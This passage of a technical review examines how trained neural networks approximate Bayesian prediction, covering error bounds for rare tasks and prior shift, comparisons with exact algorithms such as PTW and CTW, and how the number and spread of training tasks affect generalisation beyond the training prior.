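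A low average loss is therefore a good reason to trust the network on a task drawn at random from the training prior, but not on a particular task chosen for other reasons. *SelectPFN (2026)* reaches a similar conclusion for a prior-data fitted network that estimates which columns of a table influence the outcome. It proves that a small average training loss cannot certify the network's choice of columns for one fixed true function. The datasets that this function produces may have very little probability under the training prior, so the network's output on them may have little effect on the training loss.

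### A network that fails after a rare prefix

Li and Teng construct networks that come close to the upper bound, which shows that the bound is not too pessimistic. They damage the networks' predictions only after a prefix, or opening string, that almost never occurs in training.

For example, suppose the training tasks are coins with uniformly random biases, except that one task in a million is a source that alternates between heads and tails, starting with heads. A coin matches the source's first 30 flips in only about two of every ten billion sequences. After seeing those flips, the exact Bayesian predictor assigns the alternating source a probability of 99.98% and predicts the next flip almost perfectly.

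Suppose a network matches the exact predictor except that, after those 30 flips, it predicts 50–50 for up to 10,000 more flips while the alternation continues. The loss on each of these predictions is at most one bit higher than the exact predictor's, and only about one training sequence in a million begins this way, so the training loss rises by at most about 10,000 × 0.000001, or 0.01 bits. On the alternating source, however, the network makes all 10,000 bad predictions every time. Each has a squared error of 0.5² + 0.5², or 0.5, so the total is 5,000.

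In general, let r be the probability of the prefix under the training mixture. A KL gap of η allows about η/r spoiled predictions, which produce an error of about η/(2r) on a task that always begins with the prefix. If other tasks rarely produce the same prefix, r is close to w and the error is about η/(2w). This matches the single-task bound up to a constant factor, so no bound that uses only η and w can be much tighter.

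The same thing happens under the universal prior, which covers every source that a computer program can simulate. It gives each source a weight proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. Li and Teng consider sources that print m ones, a zero, a string of m bits with no short description, and then zeros forever. Little else in the prior produces the same opening, so r stays within a constant factor of w. There are infinitely many such sources, and their possible excess error grows as η2ᴷ, doubling with each extra bit in the shortest program.

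Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, worked out when in a sequence the penalty arises. After any history, a task can magnify the network's error by a factor equal to the task's posterior probability divided by its prior probability. In the alternating example, this factor is 1 before any flips, about 2,760 after 10 flips, about 795,000 after 20 and almost a million after 30. The network's error can therefore grow most when the data have already identified the task, which is when the exact predictor does best. If all the tasks look alike until the final prediction, a task's rarity doesn't magnify the error.

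Suwandi is mainly concerned with agents that use a learned predictor to choose actions. An action that was rare in training magnifies errors in the same way as a rare task, and the two factors can multiply. In one of Suwandi's examples, an agent makes a series of two-way choices and then receives a reward. The average reward is 0.5 for every series except one, where it is 0.25 but the network predicts 0.75. If the training data come from random choices and the series has 20 steps, the network's KL gap is less than a millionth of a bit. But an agent that plans with this network picks the overrated series and receives, on average, half the reward it would get from any other.

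### Between one task and the average

Most uses of a network fall between a random draw from the training prior and a single chosen task. Li and Teng's distribution-shift theorem covers these cases. As before, C is the most by which any task's frequency rises between training and use, but the network may now have an error of its own. Compared with an exact Bayesian predictor that has the test prior, the network's average excess error is at most

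(ln 2)(√log₂C + √(Cη))².

If the training and test priors are the same, C is 1 and the bound is (ln 2)η, as in the average case. If the test prior puts all its weight on one task, C is 1/w and the result is the second single-task bound above. The table shows how the bound grows between these extremes. The middle column is for an exact Bayesian predictor that still uses the training prior, and the last column is for a network with a KL gap of 0.01 bits.

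| Largest increase in a task's frequency (C) | Bound for the exact predictor | Bound for the network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 28 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 129 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 7,560 |

The exact predictor's bound grows with the logarithm of C, while the network's eventually grows in proportion to C. With this gap, the outdated prior contributes more to the bound than the network's imperfection until C reaches about 1,000, where the two contributions are equal. Above that, the network's imperfection soon dominates.

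The row for 100 applies to the earlier example of a family that made up 1% of training. The family might contain 10,000 equally common tasks, each with a weight of one in a million. The excess error averaged over the family is at most 8.9, but for someone who uses the network on only one of those tasks, the bound is still 7,560.

*Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers (Ma, Wang and Samworth, 2025)* gives a similar bound for regression with squared error. It replaces C with the average ratio of test to training probability over the test tasks, so a few tasks with a very high ratio raise the bound less. The network's contribution to the bound grows with the square root of the product of this average ratio and the training gap. To keep that contribution constant, the gap has to shrink in proportion as the ratio grows. Ma and colleagues also proved that a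 large enough transformer, trained on enough data, can make the contribution arbitrarily small for any fixed shift of this kind. In their experiments on functions of varying smoothness, the transformer's error was similar with and without a shift.

### What the worst case means for real networks

The large bounds are informative only for long sequences. Squared error is at most 2 per step, so it cannot exceed 200 over 100 flips, and a bound of 7,560 is uninformative for sequences shorter than 3,780 steps. Errors on short sequences can still be large. Spoiling the network's predictions for the last 70 of 100 flips from the alternating source would add at most 0.00007 bits to the training loss, but would produce a squared error of 35, more than twice the exact predictor's limit of 14. Log loss has no upper limit per step, so a single confident mistake can greatly increase it. If the network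 gave the true next flip a probability of one in a million, it would lose 20 bits on that flip, but the training loss would rise by only 0.00002 bits.

A more serious limitation is that the construction proves only that bad networks exist, not that gradient descent finds them. The damaged network changes its behaviour abruptly after one particular string, whereas a trained network uses the same weights for every history, so what it learns from common sequences could make its predictions on rare ones more or less accurate. The coin experiment by Genewein and colleagues used 256,000 training sequences, so a source with a weight of one in a million would probably never have appeared. The network's predictions for such a source would depend entirely on how it generalises from other coins.

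Suwandi shows that the penalty remains even when the predictor must be computable, because a program with a finite lookup table can reproduce the bad behaviour. It is still unknown which limits on memory, running time or the learning procedure would remove it. Wakayama and Suzuki's work suggests that some limits on the network help. They restrict the size of the weights in a simplified transformer, which prevents its output from changing too sharply with its input, and their bound for shifted inputs grows only in proportion to the shift. However, their result concerns new inputs rather than rare tasks, and ordinary transformers don't satisfy its assumptions.

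Experiments give some support to the idea that trained networks do worse on tasks that were rare in training. Hülskamp and colleagues found that the remaining error of prior-data fitted networks was concentrated on a small share of inputs, plausibly those that are rare under the training prior. The experiments in *SelectPFN* varied the prior directly. One family of functions in its prior has variables that matter only in combination, such as sin(x₃x₄). A network trained without this family detected each of these two variables in an average of 6% of datasets with 800 rows, compared with 36% for one trained with it. In a controlled comparison, detection rose steadily with the family's weight in the prior. These results don't isolate the network's own error, though, because the exact posterior also needs more data to detect a variable when the relevant family is rare.

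None of the theorems covers tasks outside the support. Such a task has zero weight, so η/w is infinite and there is no bound. The theorems also do not cover sequences longer than those in training, because a small KL gap over 100 steps does not restrict the predictions at step 101. Li and Teng leave longer sequences as an open problem.

Checking that η is small enough is also difficult. A test on 100,000 new sequences from the training prior would miss a one-in-a-million source about 90% of the time. The gap may also be infinite if the network gives zero probability to something that can happen but was absent from its training data. Li and Teng therefore also prove versions of their results that assume only a small squared distance between the network and the exact predictor. This distance is always finite over a fixed number of steps.

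The most direct remedy is to mix more of the rare tasks into training. Li and Teng also propose two changes to the training objective, which they analyse mathematically. If the trainers know which family each task belongs to, they can measure the KL gap separately for each family and minimise the largest gap. The average excess error within a family is then at most ln 2 times that family's own gap, however small its share of training. This method requires family labels during training, but not when people use the network.

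The other change is to square each sequence's log loss before averaging, so that rare, very large losses count for more. In the alternating example, the damaged network's 10,000 extra bits added only 0.01 to the ordinary loss. With squaring, they would add about 100. Under this objective, the bound for a single task grows with the square root of η/w rather than with η/w, where η is now the gap in the new loss. However, the Bayesian mixture is no longer exactly the best predictor, and the bound gains a term that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length.

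## Learned predictors compared with exact algorithms

To find out how trained networks handle unfamiliar data, researchers give the same data to a network and an exact Bayesian algorithm and compare their losses. The network's regret then splits as follows:

network's regret = exact predictor's regret + (network's loss − exact predictor's loss).

The exact predictor's regret comes from its prior and from having to learn the task. The difference in brackets is the network's contribution. Averaged over the training prior, that difference is the amortisation error, so it can't be negative. On other data it can have either sign, so a network may do better than the algorithm it approximates.

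Comparing a learned predictor with an exact algorithm requires a prior that is complex enough to be interesting but still has an exact solution. In 2023, Genewein and colleagues used two such priors over sequences of coin flips in which the coin's bias changes at hidden times.

### Coins that change without warning

Each stretch of flips with a single coin is a segment, and the predictor is not given the points where the coin changes. The bias in each segment comes from a Beta(½, ½) distribution. For a single segment, the exact predictor is the (heads + ½)/(flips + 1) rule given earlier, known as the KT estimator. It adapts slowly after a switch. If a coin gives 90 heads in 100 flips and its replacement gives 1 head in the next 10, the estimator still gives heads a probability of 0.82, compared with 0.14 if its counts had restarted at the switch.

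An exact predictor has to average over every possible set of switching points, and a sequence of 256 flips has 2²⁵⁵ such sets. But two algorithms can compute this average efficiently, each for its own prior.

Partition tree weighting (PTW) uses a prior built by repeated halving. The sequence has a switch at its midpoint with probability ½. If it does, each half has a switch at its own midpoint with probability ½, and so on down to single flips. In a sequence of 256 flips, a lone switch after flip 128 has a prior probability of 1/8. PTW cannot place a lone switch after flip 100, because it must first split at flips 128, 64, 96, 112 and 104. The resulting set of six switches has a prior probability of 1/8,192, and PTW has to estimate a new bias after each of the five unnecessary ones.

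LIN, the other algorithm, averages over all sets of switching points directly. Its prior ends a segment at its mth flip with probability 1/(2m), if the segment has lasted that long. A lone switch has a probability of about 1/102,000 after flip 128 and 1/78,000 after flip 100, so the prior doesn't favor powers of two such as 128. But LIN's computing time grows with the square of the sequence length.

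The table compares these priors with the distribution Genewein and colleagues used for unfamiliar data, in which every segment length from 1 to 256 is equally likely.

| Distribution | Sequences of 256 flips with no switch | Average number of switches | Where switches tend to fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTW prior | 50% | 4 | The middle, then the quarters, then the eighths |
| LIN prior | 3.5% | 17 | Early in the sequence and soon after other switches |
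| Random uniform | 0.4% | 1.7 | Anywhere, somewhat more often late |

### Familiar and unfamiliar switching points

Genewein and colleagues trained five types of network on sequences of 256 flips: a plain recurrent network (RNN), an LSTM, a version of each with an added stack, and a transformer. They trained each type from ten random starting points, tested it on 10,000 new sequences, and measured its regret against a predictor that knows every switching point and bias.

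On data from the training prior, the best run of each network type came very close to the exact algorithm, although the plain RNN was slightly worse on PTW data. On LIN data, all fifty runs matched LIN almost exactly. When the switches came at fixed intervals, the networks learned the schedule and did as well as a KT estimator restarted at every switch. A later review, *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026), reports a difference in regret between the networks and PTW of around 0.01 nats, or 0.014 bits, over a whole sequence. The gap of 0.01 bits in the last section's examples is therefore realistic for a small, well-trained network.

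The researchers then tested the same networks on random uniform segments. LIN gives every set of switching points some probability, and PTW can represent any set by adding unnecessary switches, so this shift stays within the support of both priors. KL(w′ ‖ w) bounds the extra loss from using the wrong prior. For LIN, the bound is roughly 8 bits per sequence, relative to an exact predictor with the random uniform prior.

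The networks trained on LIN data had nearly the same regret as LIN itself, whatever their architecture. Almost all of their extra loss on the new data therefore came from the prior, and a network that approximated LIN more closely would not have avoided it.

The networks trained on PTW data did slightly better than PTW, and the types that had matched PTW most closely in training had the smallest advantage. A plausible explanation is that PTW's prior concentrates probability on a few exact switch positions, such as flip 128. A network that approximates PTW imperfectly may spread some of that probability over neighbouring flips, which makes its predictions slightly worse on PTW data but better when switches can fall anywhere. LIN has no such favoured positions, so the same spreading would change little. On the sloped sine, a network also beat the exact posterior by deviating from it.

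This advantage was small and depended on the test data, so it isn't a general reason to prefer a less accurate network. If the real switches had fallen at flip 128 even more often than in training, blurring would have increased the loss. But the result shows that a lower loss on the training prior doesn't guarantee a lower loss elsewhere, even for networks with the same prior and training data.

Genewein and colleagues also trained networks directly on random uniform segments. These networks had lower regret on such data than LIN, which is exact for a different prior. No exact algorithm is known for the random uniform prior, so the networks' remaining amortisation error is unknown, but it evidently added less regret than LIN's wrong prior did.

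### Longer sequences

Genewein and colleagues next took networks trained on 256 flips of PTW data and tested them on sequences of up to 4,096 flips. This changes the prior as well as the length, because the PTW prior depends on how long the sequence is. With 256 flips, the probability of a switch after flip 128 is ½. With 512, the first possible split is at flip 256, and the probability of a switch after flip 128 falls to ¼. A network trained on the shorter sequences therefore has the wrong prior for longer ones from the first flip.

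Within the trained length, this part of the problem is small. Write PTW₈ for the exact predictor on 256 (2⁸) flips and PTW₉ for the one on 512. In the longer sequence, either all 512 flips form one segment or the first half follows the PTW₈ prior, so the first 256 flips x have probability

PTW₉(x) = ½ KT(x) + ½ PTW₈(x).

PTW₈ gives the single-segment case a weight of ½, so KT(x) is at most 2 PTW₈(x), and PTW₉(x) is therefore at most 1.5 PTW₈(x). Using PTW₈ instead of PTW₉ on the first half of a 512-flip sequence thus adds at most log₂ 1.5, or 0.58 bits, to the log loss. Even for sequences of 4,096 flips, the added loss over the first 256 is less than 1 bit, by the same argument. The training prior doesn't define any predictions after flip 256, so the network's predictions there depend on how it generalises.

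All five types of network fell further behind PTW as the sequences grew longer, though their predictions remained reasonably good. The LSTM and stack-LSTM degraded least. On an example sequence of 512 flips, the transformer's predictions worsened from about flip 256, while those of the recurrent networks stayed stable.

Another experiment gives better evidence of how much the prior contributes to the extra loss. The researchers trained networks on sequences of 32 flips and tested them on shorter and longer ones. At both shorter and longer lengths, they did worse than networks trained at the tested length. The network has already handled every position in a shorter sequence, so the extra loss there most likely comes from the prior. For example, half of all 16-flip sequences have a switch after flip 8, but a network trained on 32 flips should give that switch a probability of only ¼. On longer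 sequences, the wrong prior and the network's own errors both contribute, and this experiment can't separate them.

The learned prior affects predictions on individual sequences. On a 512-flip sequence with no switches, most of the LSTM's extra loss relative to PTW₉ came around flips 128 and 384. The extra loss at flip 128 would be expected if the LSTM gave a switch there a probability of ½ instead of ¼. Flip 384 is 128 flips past the trained length, so the LSTM may track its position in cycles that partly repeat. Training sequences ended at flip 256, and the networks gave a switch there too low a probability, whereas PTW₉ gives it ½. All except the transformer therefore did better than PTW₉ at that point on sequences with no switches, and the networks did worse when a switch occurred.

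A different data source separates the two effects. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) trained networks on variable-order Markov sources, in which the number of past symbols that matter depends on what those symbols were. For example, after a 0 the next flip might come from one coin, whatever came earlier, while after a 1 the choice of coin might also depend on the symbol before the 1. The exact predictor is context tree weighting (CTW), which averages over all such rules up to a maximum depth. Its prior doesn't depend on the sequence length, so it remains exact at any length, and any new gap between a network and CTW on longer sequences must come from the network.

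On 6,000 sequences of 256 symbols, the largest transformer matched CTW and the largest LSTM came close. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the LSTMs became gradually worse, whereas the transformers failed badly. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* attributes this failure to the signals that mark each symbol's position in a transformer's input. Beyond the trained length, these signals take values that never occurred in training. An LSTM has no such signals and applies the same update at every step.

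These results apply to particular small transformers. Genewein and colleagues compared three ways of encoding position and kept the one with the lowest regret on sequences of 256 flips, the length used in training. They did not test one of the alternatives, ALiBi, on longer sequences, although it comes from a paper about training on short inputs and testing on long ones. The encoding that works best at the training length could easily differ from the one that works best on longer sequences.

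The 2026 review concludes that a network's behaviour outside its training distribution depends on its architecture rather than on Bayesian theory. That fits the tests on longer sequences, but it overstates the role of architecture when the prior changes. On random uniform segments, the Bayesian algorithm predicted the regret of the LIN-trained networks very well, and five different architectures gave nearly the same result.

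### Regression outside the trained range

*Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (Rabinowitz, 2019) tested LSTMs on two regression problems in which an exact Bayesian predictor would behave very differently outside the training range. The paper compared the LSTMs with this predictor only on tasks within that range, but the predictor's formulas also determine what it would do on tasks outside it.

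In the linear problem, each task is a random matrix W that turns an input vector into an output vector, with a little noise. A matrix's singular values are the amounts by which it stretches inputs in different directions. The LSTM received 20 examples per task. After each example, Rabinowitz tested what the network had learned by holding the history fixed, querying the network with 100 new inputs and fitting a matrix to its outputs.

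For singular values that were common in training, the LSTM behaved much like the exact Bayesian predictor and learned them all at about the same rate. A singular value 50 times smaller than another took the LSTM only 1.05 times as long to learn, compared with about 9 times as long for an ordinary network trained by gradient descent on a single matrix. Above the 95th percentile of the training distribution, the LSTM recovered a smaller fraction of the true singular value as that value increased.

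An exact Bayesian predictor would not have this problem. Apart from noise, its estimate is the true matrix multiplied by

(XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ XᵀX,

where X contains the inputs seen so far, I is the identity matrix and σ² is the noise variance, here 0.0001. This factor doesn't depend on the size of W, so the exact predictor recovers the same fraction of a large singular value as of a small one. After a few examples, that fraction is nearly 1. The shortfall on large values therefore came from the network.

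Rabinowitz suggested that the LSTM saturates when the target outputs are too large. The LSTM's limit rose or fell with the scale of the training matrices. Singular values smaller than any in training did not cause this problem. The large matrices were still within the prior's support, because the prior gives positive density to matrices of every size.

In the nonlinear problem, each task was a sum of sine waves with different frequencies and random offsets. Rabinowitz trained an LSTM only on waves that complete three, four or five cycles over the input range, then tested it on functions with other frequencies. Fourier analysis of its predictions showed that it learned the trained frequencies as usual and did not fit the others at all.

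Here the exact predictor would fail in the same way. Its prediction is an average of functions that contain only three, four or five cycles, so it contains only those frequencies too. No amount of data could make it fit a wave with two cycles. The failure therefore doesn't require any error by the network, even though it looks more dramatic than the one on large matrices. A better approximation to the same Bayesian predictor would fix the failure on large matrices, but fitting the missing frequencies requires a different prior.

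### Sampling as the reference

Most useful statistical models have no exact algorithm to compare with, so researchers use slower approximations as the reference. Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?* for transformers that output samples from the full posterior distribution over a model's unknown quantities. These transformers build on the idea behind prior-data fitted networks, which normally predict a single missing label. They add a continuous normalizing flow, a network that gradually turns random noise into samples from the desired distribution.

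Reuter and colleagues used transformers to draw posterior samples for generalised linear models, which extend linear regression to outcomes such as counts or yes-or-no answers, and for latent factor models, which explain many measured variables by a few hidden ones. The methods they compared against included Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which explores the posterior by a long random walk, and variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior. On real-world datasets, they found that the transformers' samples were similar in quality to those from the best versions of both methods.

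Real datasets don't come from the synthetic training prior, so this comparison tests the network under prior mismatch, and the network seems to have added little error of its own. The evidence is weaker than a comparison with PTW or CTW would provide. The reference methods also make errors, so a small difference could come from them or from the network. Similar average quality could also hide large errors on a few unusual datasets. And if the statistical model is wrong for the data, MCMC and the transformer can give nearly the same poor answer.

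### Training on the output of random programs

If the test prior is unknown, one option is to make the training prior extremely broad. *Universal priors* shows that, for estimating the hidden rates behind a set of counts, some priors have an exact Bayesian estimator that adapts to arbitrary test distributions. In a much more general attempt, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks to approximate prediction under the last section's universal prior, which favours sources with short programs.

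No computer can calculate exact predictions under the universal prior, but one can easily draw approximate samples from it by generating a random program, running it and recording its output. Grau-Moya and colleagues used a minimal programming language with seven instructions, gave each program 1,000 steps and 200 memory cells, and stopped it after 256 output symbols. These limits make the training prior narrower than the universal one.

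Most random programs produce dull output, such as a single repeated symbol. The researchers proved that they could favour more interesting programs without losing universality. This holds if the method of drawing programs is computable and gives every finite opening of a program a positive probability that shrinks to zero as the opening gets longer. A suitable method increased the share of interesting programs by a factor of 137.

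Universality in this sense is a property of the prior, and a finite training run samples only a small part of that prior. If the seven instructions are equally likely, a specific program of 20 instructions has a probability of about one in 80 million billion. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained on 64 million sequences, so such a program almost certainly never appeared. In some cases this matters less because other programs produce the same output. The remaining programs are rare tasks of the kind discussed in the last section.

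For comparison, the researchers calculated an upper bound on the exact predictor's loss from the length of the program that produced each output, after removing redundant instructions. All of their networks had a loss below this bound, even though they weren't given the program. But the exact predictor also includes every other program with the same output, so its loss can be below the bound too, by an unknown amount. The result therefore doesn't show how close the networks came to exact prediction.

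The researchers then tested the networks on two sets of tasks they had not trained on. The first was 15 algorithmic problems, such as reversing a string or doing modular arithmetic. Transformers transferred best to these, but the gain in accuracy was small. The second was the variable-order Markov sources, for which the researchers retrained the networks on programs with a two-symbol output alphabet. LSTMs did best there, compared with a baseline that gives both symbols equal probability. Some of what the networks learned from random programs was therefore useful on other tasks. CTW gives the lowest possible average loss on the Markov sources, but the networks' extra loss relative to CTW comes from both their different prior and their own errors.

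*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes a related objection, that a low log loss doesn't show that a network weights possible programs by their length, as Solomonoff induction (exact Bayesian prediction under the universal prior) does. A low log loss is necessary for Solomonoff induction, but any capable predictor lowers its loss by exploiting visible statistical regularities. The objection has less force against the CTW experiments, where researchers could compare the network's predictions with the exact ones symbol by symbol and found that they nearly coincided.

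The same difficulty applies to large language models. The 2026 review describes an earlier experiment that used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained only on text, to compress other kinds of data. Compression measures the same thing as log loss, because a better prediction allows a shorter code. Not counting the model's own size, Chinchilla reduced image patches to 48.0% of their original size, compared with 61.7% for PNG, and speech recordings to 21.0%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC. Networks with up to 20 million parameters compressed the types of data in their training set well but did not show this kind of transfer. For example, a network trained on text and images did poorly on audio.

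The review leaves open why the large models succeed. Their training text may be so varied that images and sound resemble sources already inside their prior, or their architecture may happen to generalise well beyond it. Comparing the models with PNG and FLAC can't separate these explanations, because neither compressor shows what an exact Bayesian with Chinchilla's training prior would have predicted.

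## The number of training tasks and generalisation beyond the prior

A trained network can sometimes learn a task outside the support of its training prior, which an exact Bayesian predictor with that prior can't do however much data it sees. This happens when training leaves the network close to the exact predictor for a broader prior instead of the one for its training prior. The network then does worse than the exact predictor for its training prior on the training tasks, but better on new ones. The clearest evidence comes from networks trained on a fixed list of tasks, because researchers can compute both exact predictors and see which one the network resembles.

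### Regression with a fixed list of tasks

The standard test comes from *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023). Each task is a vector w of eight weights. An input x is a vector of eight random numbers, and its output is wᵀx plus Gaussian noise with variance σ² = 0.25. The network sees up to 16 input-output pairs from one task and predicts each output from its input and the pairs before it.

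In the coin experiments, each training sequence had a newly drawn bias. Here, the researchers drew M weight vectors once from a standard Gaussian and used only those in training, with new inputs and noise each time. The training prior is therefore uniform over these M vectors, and every other weight vector lies outside its support.

Let Sᵢ be the sum of squared errors that the listed vector wᵢ makes on the examples so far. The exact predictor for the list estimates the weights as

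ŵ = Σᵢ wᵢ exp(−Sᵢ/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−Sⱼ/2σ²),

which is an average over the list, weighted by how well each vector fits. For the full Gaussian prior, the exact estimate is ridge regression,

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where the rows of X are the inputs so far, y contains their outputs and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression is least squares with a slight pull towards zero. Both methods then predict ŵᵀx.

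Suppose there is a single weight, the list contains only the slopes 1 and −1, and the true slope is 2.5. After four noise-free examples at x = 1, the list predictor assigns almost all its probability to a slope of 1. Ridge regression estimates 2.35 and gets closer to 2.5 with every further example.

Raventós and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 128 million sequences for each of many list lengths. With up to about 64 tasks, its error matched that of the list predictor, so it did very well on listed tasks and poorly on new ones. With longer lists, it moved towards ridge regression. The list predictor also approaches ridge regression as the list fills the task space, but much more slowly than the transformer did.

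To find the threshold, they increased the number of training sequences while keeping the list of tasks fixed. With 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, more data moved the network away from ridge regression. With 32,768 tasks or more, more data moved it closer to ridge regression, even though the list predictor would have given a lower training loss. They therefore placed the threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks.

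Perhaps the network can't store thousands of vectors precisely and treats each one as a small cloud. A similar blurring may explain the slight advantage of the networks trained on PTW data. Raventós and colleagues tested the blurring explanation by replacing each listed vector with a Gaussian cloud, choosing the width that gave the best results on new tasks. The network still did better than this smoothed predictor at intermediate list lengths, so blurring alone doesn't explain its performance.

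The threshold also rose slowly with the number of weights, from roughly 16,000 tasks for eight weights to 33,000 for 16 and 66,000 for 32. A list that covered the space of possible vectors evenly would have to grow exponentially with the number of weights.

### Whether the generalisation lasts

Below the threshold, enough training produces the list predictor, which has the lowest possible training loss. The network first approaches ridge regression and later moves away from it, a pattern researchers call transient generalisation. Above the threshold, Raventós and colleagues saw no such shift, even when they trained a smaller network for two million steps. They concluded that the learning dynamics differ on the two sides of the threshold, and that undertraining alone doesn't explain the result.

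Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues dispute this in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025). They point out that the earlier evidence measured only the network's distance from ridge regression. In their runs with 256 or 512 tasks, the network moved closer to both predictors over 100,000 steps, but it approached the list predictor faster. The turn toward the list predictor may therefore come after more training than anyone has tried.

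A later theory supports the view that generalisation from a finite list is temporary. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) replaces the regression tasks with a list of D dice. Each die has K faces with random probabilities, and the training data consist of N sequences of T rolls. The exact predictor for all possible dice is the K-sided version of Laplace's rule, which gives each face probability (count + 1)/(rolls + K).

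Their argument counts how many numbers a learner has to estimate. Laplace's rule is one of a family of linear maps from counts to predictions with K² parameters, so learning it from NT rolls leaves an excess loss of about K²/(2NT). It becomes worth using when this excess falls below G, its average advantage over guessing all faces equally. Specialising on the list requires D(K − 1) face probabilities and leaves an excess of about D(K − 1)/(2NT). The two predictors should therefore appear at around

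N = K²/(2TG) for Laplace's rule and N = DK/T for the list.

With 512 dice, 32 faces and 128 rolls per sequence, these formulas give about 17 sequences for Laplace's rule and 128 for the list. Only the second number depends on D, so a longer list extends the range of training-set sizes over which the network generalises, but the range stays finite. Cagnetta and Christensen trained one-layer transformers, and the results matched both scales without any fitted constants. The loss on new dice fell and then rose steeply as the training set grew. They conclude that specialisation is inevitable unless something limits the network or its training.

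Such a limit probably applied in the regression experiments. A list of 32,768 vectors with eight weights each contains about 262,000 numbers, and the network was trained on about two billion examples, or nearly 8,000 per number. The theory is for dice, so this comparison is rough, but the network's capacity or the optimiser seems more likely than a shortage of data to have kept it close to ridge regression. In line with this, Raventós and colleagues found that making their smaller network larger raised the threshold, while weight decay, which penalises large weights, lowered it.

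The list also matters less on long sequences. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) compares the exact predictors for sources in which each symbol depends on the one before. The list predictor nears its best loss after about 100 symbols, because it only has to identify the source. The predictor for all such sources must estimate every transition probability, and takes about 10,000 symbols to reach a comparable loss.

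Similar predictions can come from different beliefs about the task. To estimate these beliefs, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, had a network continue a sequence many times from its own predictions and estimated the task from each completed sequence. The spread of these estimates approximates the network's posterior. The threshold and the transient generalisation also appeared in these posteriors. With a list of eight regression tasks, however, the network's posterior on data from new tasks didn't match that of either exact predictor. Aswadi and colleagues couldn't tell whether the network does something else on such data or the conditions for the method fail.

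### Fit against complexity

Why would training produce ridge regression at all, when the list predictor fits the training data better? Wurgaft and colleagues explain it as a trade-off between fit and complexity. They treat the two exact predictors as rival hypotheses about the training data and write the log odds in favour of the list predictor as

γN¹⁻ᵅ ΔL − ΔC.

Here N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the list predictor's average training loss is than ridge regression's. ΔC is how much higher its complexity is, after raising each complexity to a power β. Compressing the code and data that each predictor needs gives an estimate of its complexity. The list predictor must store the list, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks, whereas ridge regression always needs the same few lines of code.

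Early in training N is small, so complexity outweighs fit and the formula favours ridge regression. As N grows, the difference in fit comes to outweigh complexity. A longer list delays the switch by raising ΔC and lowering ΔL. The formula therefore predicts that the switching time grows more than proportionally with list length, as it did in most of their runs. Cagnetta and Christensen predict proportional growth, but in the number of training sequences available rather than in training steps.

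For each setting, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only α, β and γ, then predicted the network's output by averaging the two predictors, weighted by these odds. Across 72 maps, each covering 11 training runs, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variance in the network's regression predictions. It did about as well for draws from urns and slightly worse for classification. Wider networks specialised more readily, which appeared in the fit as a smaller complexity penalty.

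Wurgaft and colleagues cautiously argue that this restores a Bayesian account, with the inference now taking place during training, if networks are assumed to favour simple strategies and use data inefficiently. They are right that "non-Bayesian" only makes sense relative to a stated prior, since ridge regression is exact for the Gaussian one. But assuming inefficient use of data departs considerably from Bayes' rule, under which the evidence from independent sequences grows in proportion to N. The fitted networks accumulated evidence more slowly, and without α the formula predicted that they would specialise much faster than they did. Networks trained at a constant learning rate also tended to stop partway to the list predictor, although the formula predicts that they should continue. Gradually lowering the learning rate helped in some runs but not in others.

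The formula also fixes the weights of the two predictors before a sequence begins, whereas a full Bayesian would keep revising them during the sequence. Suppose the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of a list of dice, and the next sequence comes from a new die. The full Bayesian would soon discover that the list is wrong, and would lose at most 10 bits in total compared with Laplace's rule. With fixed weights, the loss could be as high as 10 bits on each roll. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their formula to sequences from listed tasks, so its success is good evidence about which strategy training will produce, but much weaker evidence that the resulting network handles unfamiliar data as a Bayesian would.

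### How widely the training tasks must spread

In the list experiments, the new tasks came from the same Gaussian distribution as the listed tasks and so lay among them. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, instead kept a region of tasks out of training. Each task was a weight vector with ten entries and a length of one, which makes it a point on a sphere. They trained transformers on the tasks within an angle φ of a fixed pole, a region called a cap. The cap covers half the sphere when φ is 90° and all of it when φ is 180°.

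Networks trained on caps narrower than about 120° worked well only on directions inside the cap. Networks trained on wider caps worked about equally well on all directions, including those almost opposite the pole. When the outputs contained noise, the change came at about 135°.

The exact Bayesian predictor for the cap can't do this, because it settles on the nearest allowed direction, at the edge of the cap. If the cap extends to 120° and the true task lies at 175°, its estimate remains 55° off, which gives a mean squared error of about 0.85. The network's error at 175° was close to zero.

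The share of the sphere covered in training doesn't explain the threshold. A 120° cap covers about 94% of all directions in ten dimensions but only 75% in three, and Goddard and colleagues found the change near 120° in both. The depth of the network made no difference either. The threshold did differ for other kinds of task. It was about 135° in a classification problem, and about 60° or 135° when the tasks were small neural networks, depending on how the researchers drew those networks' parameters.

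They also trained 480 networks, varying the width of the cap and the number of training tasks (from 4 to 2,048). Networks trained on few tasks did poorly on all new tasks. Those trained on many tasks from a narrow cap handled new tasks inside the cap. Only those trained on many tasks from a wide cap handled the whole sphere, so a large number of similar tasks did not make up for a lack of variety.

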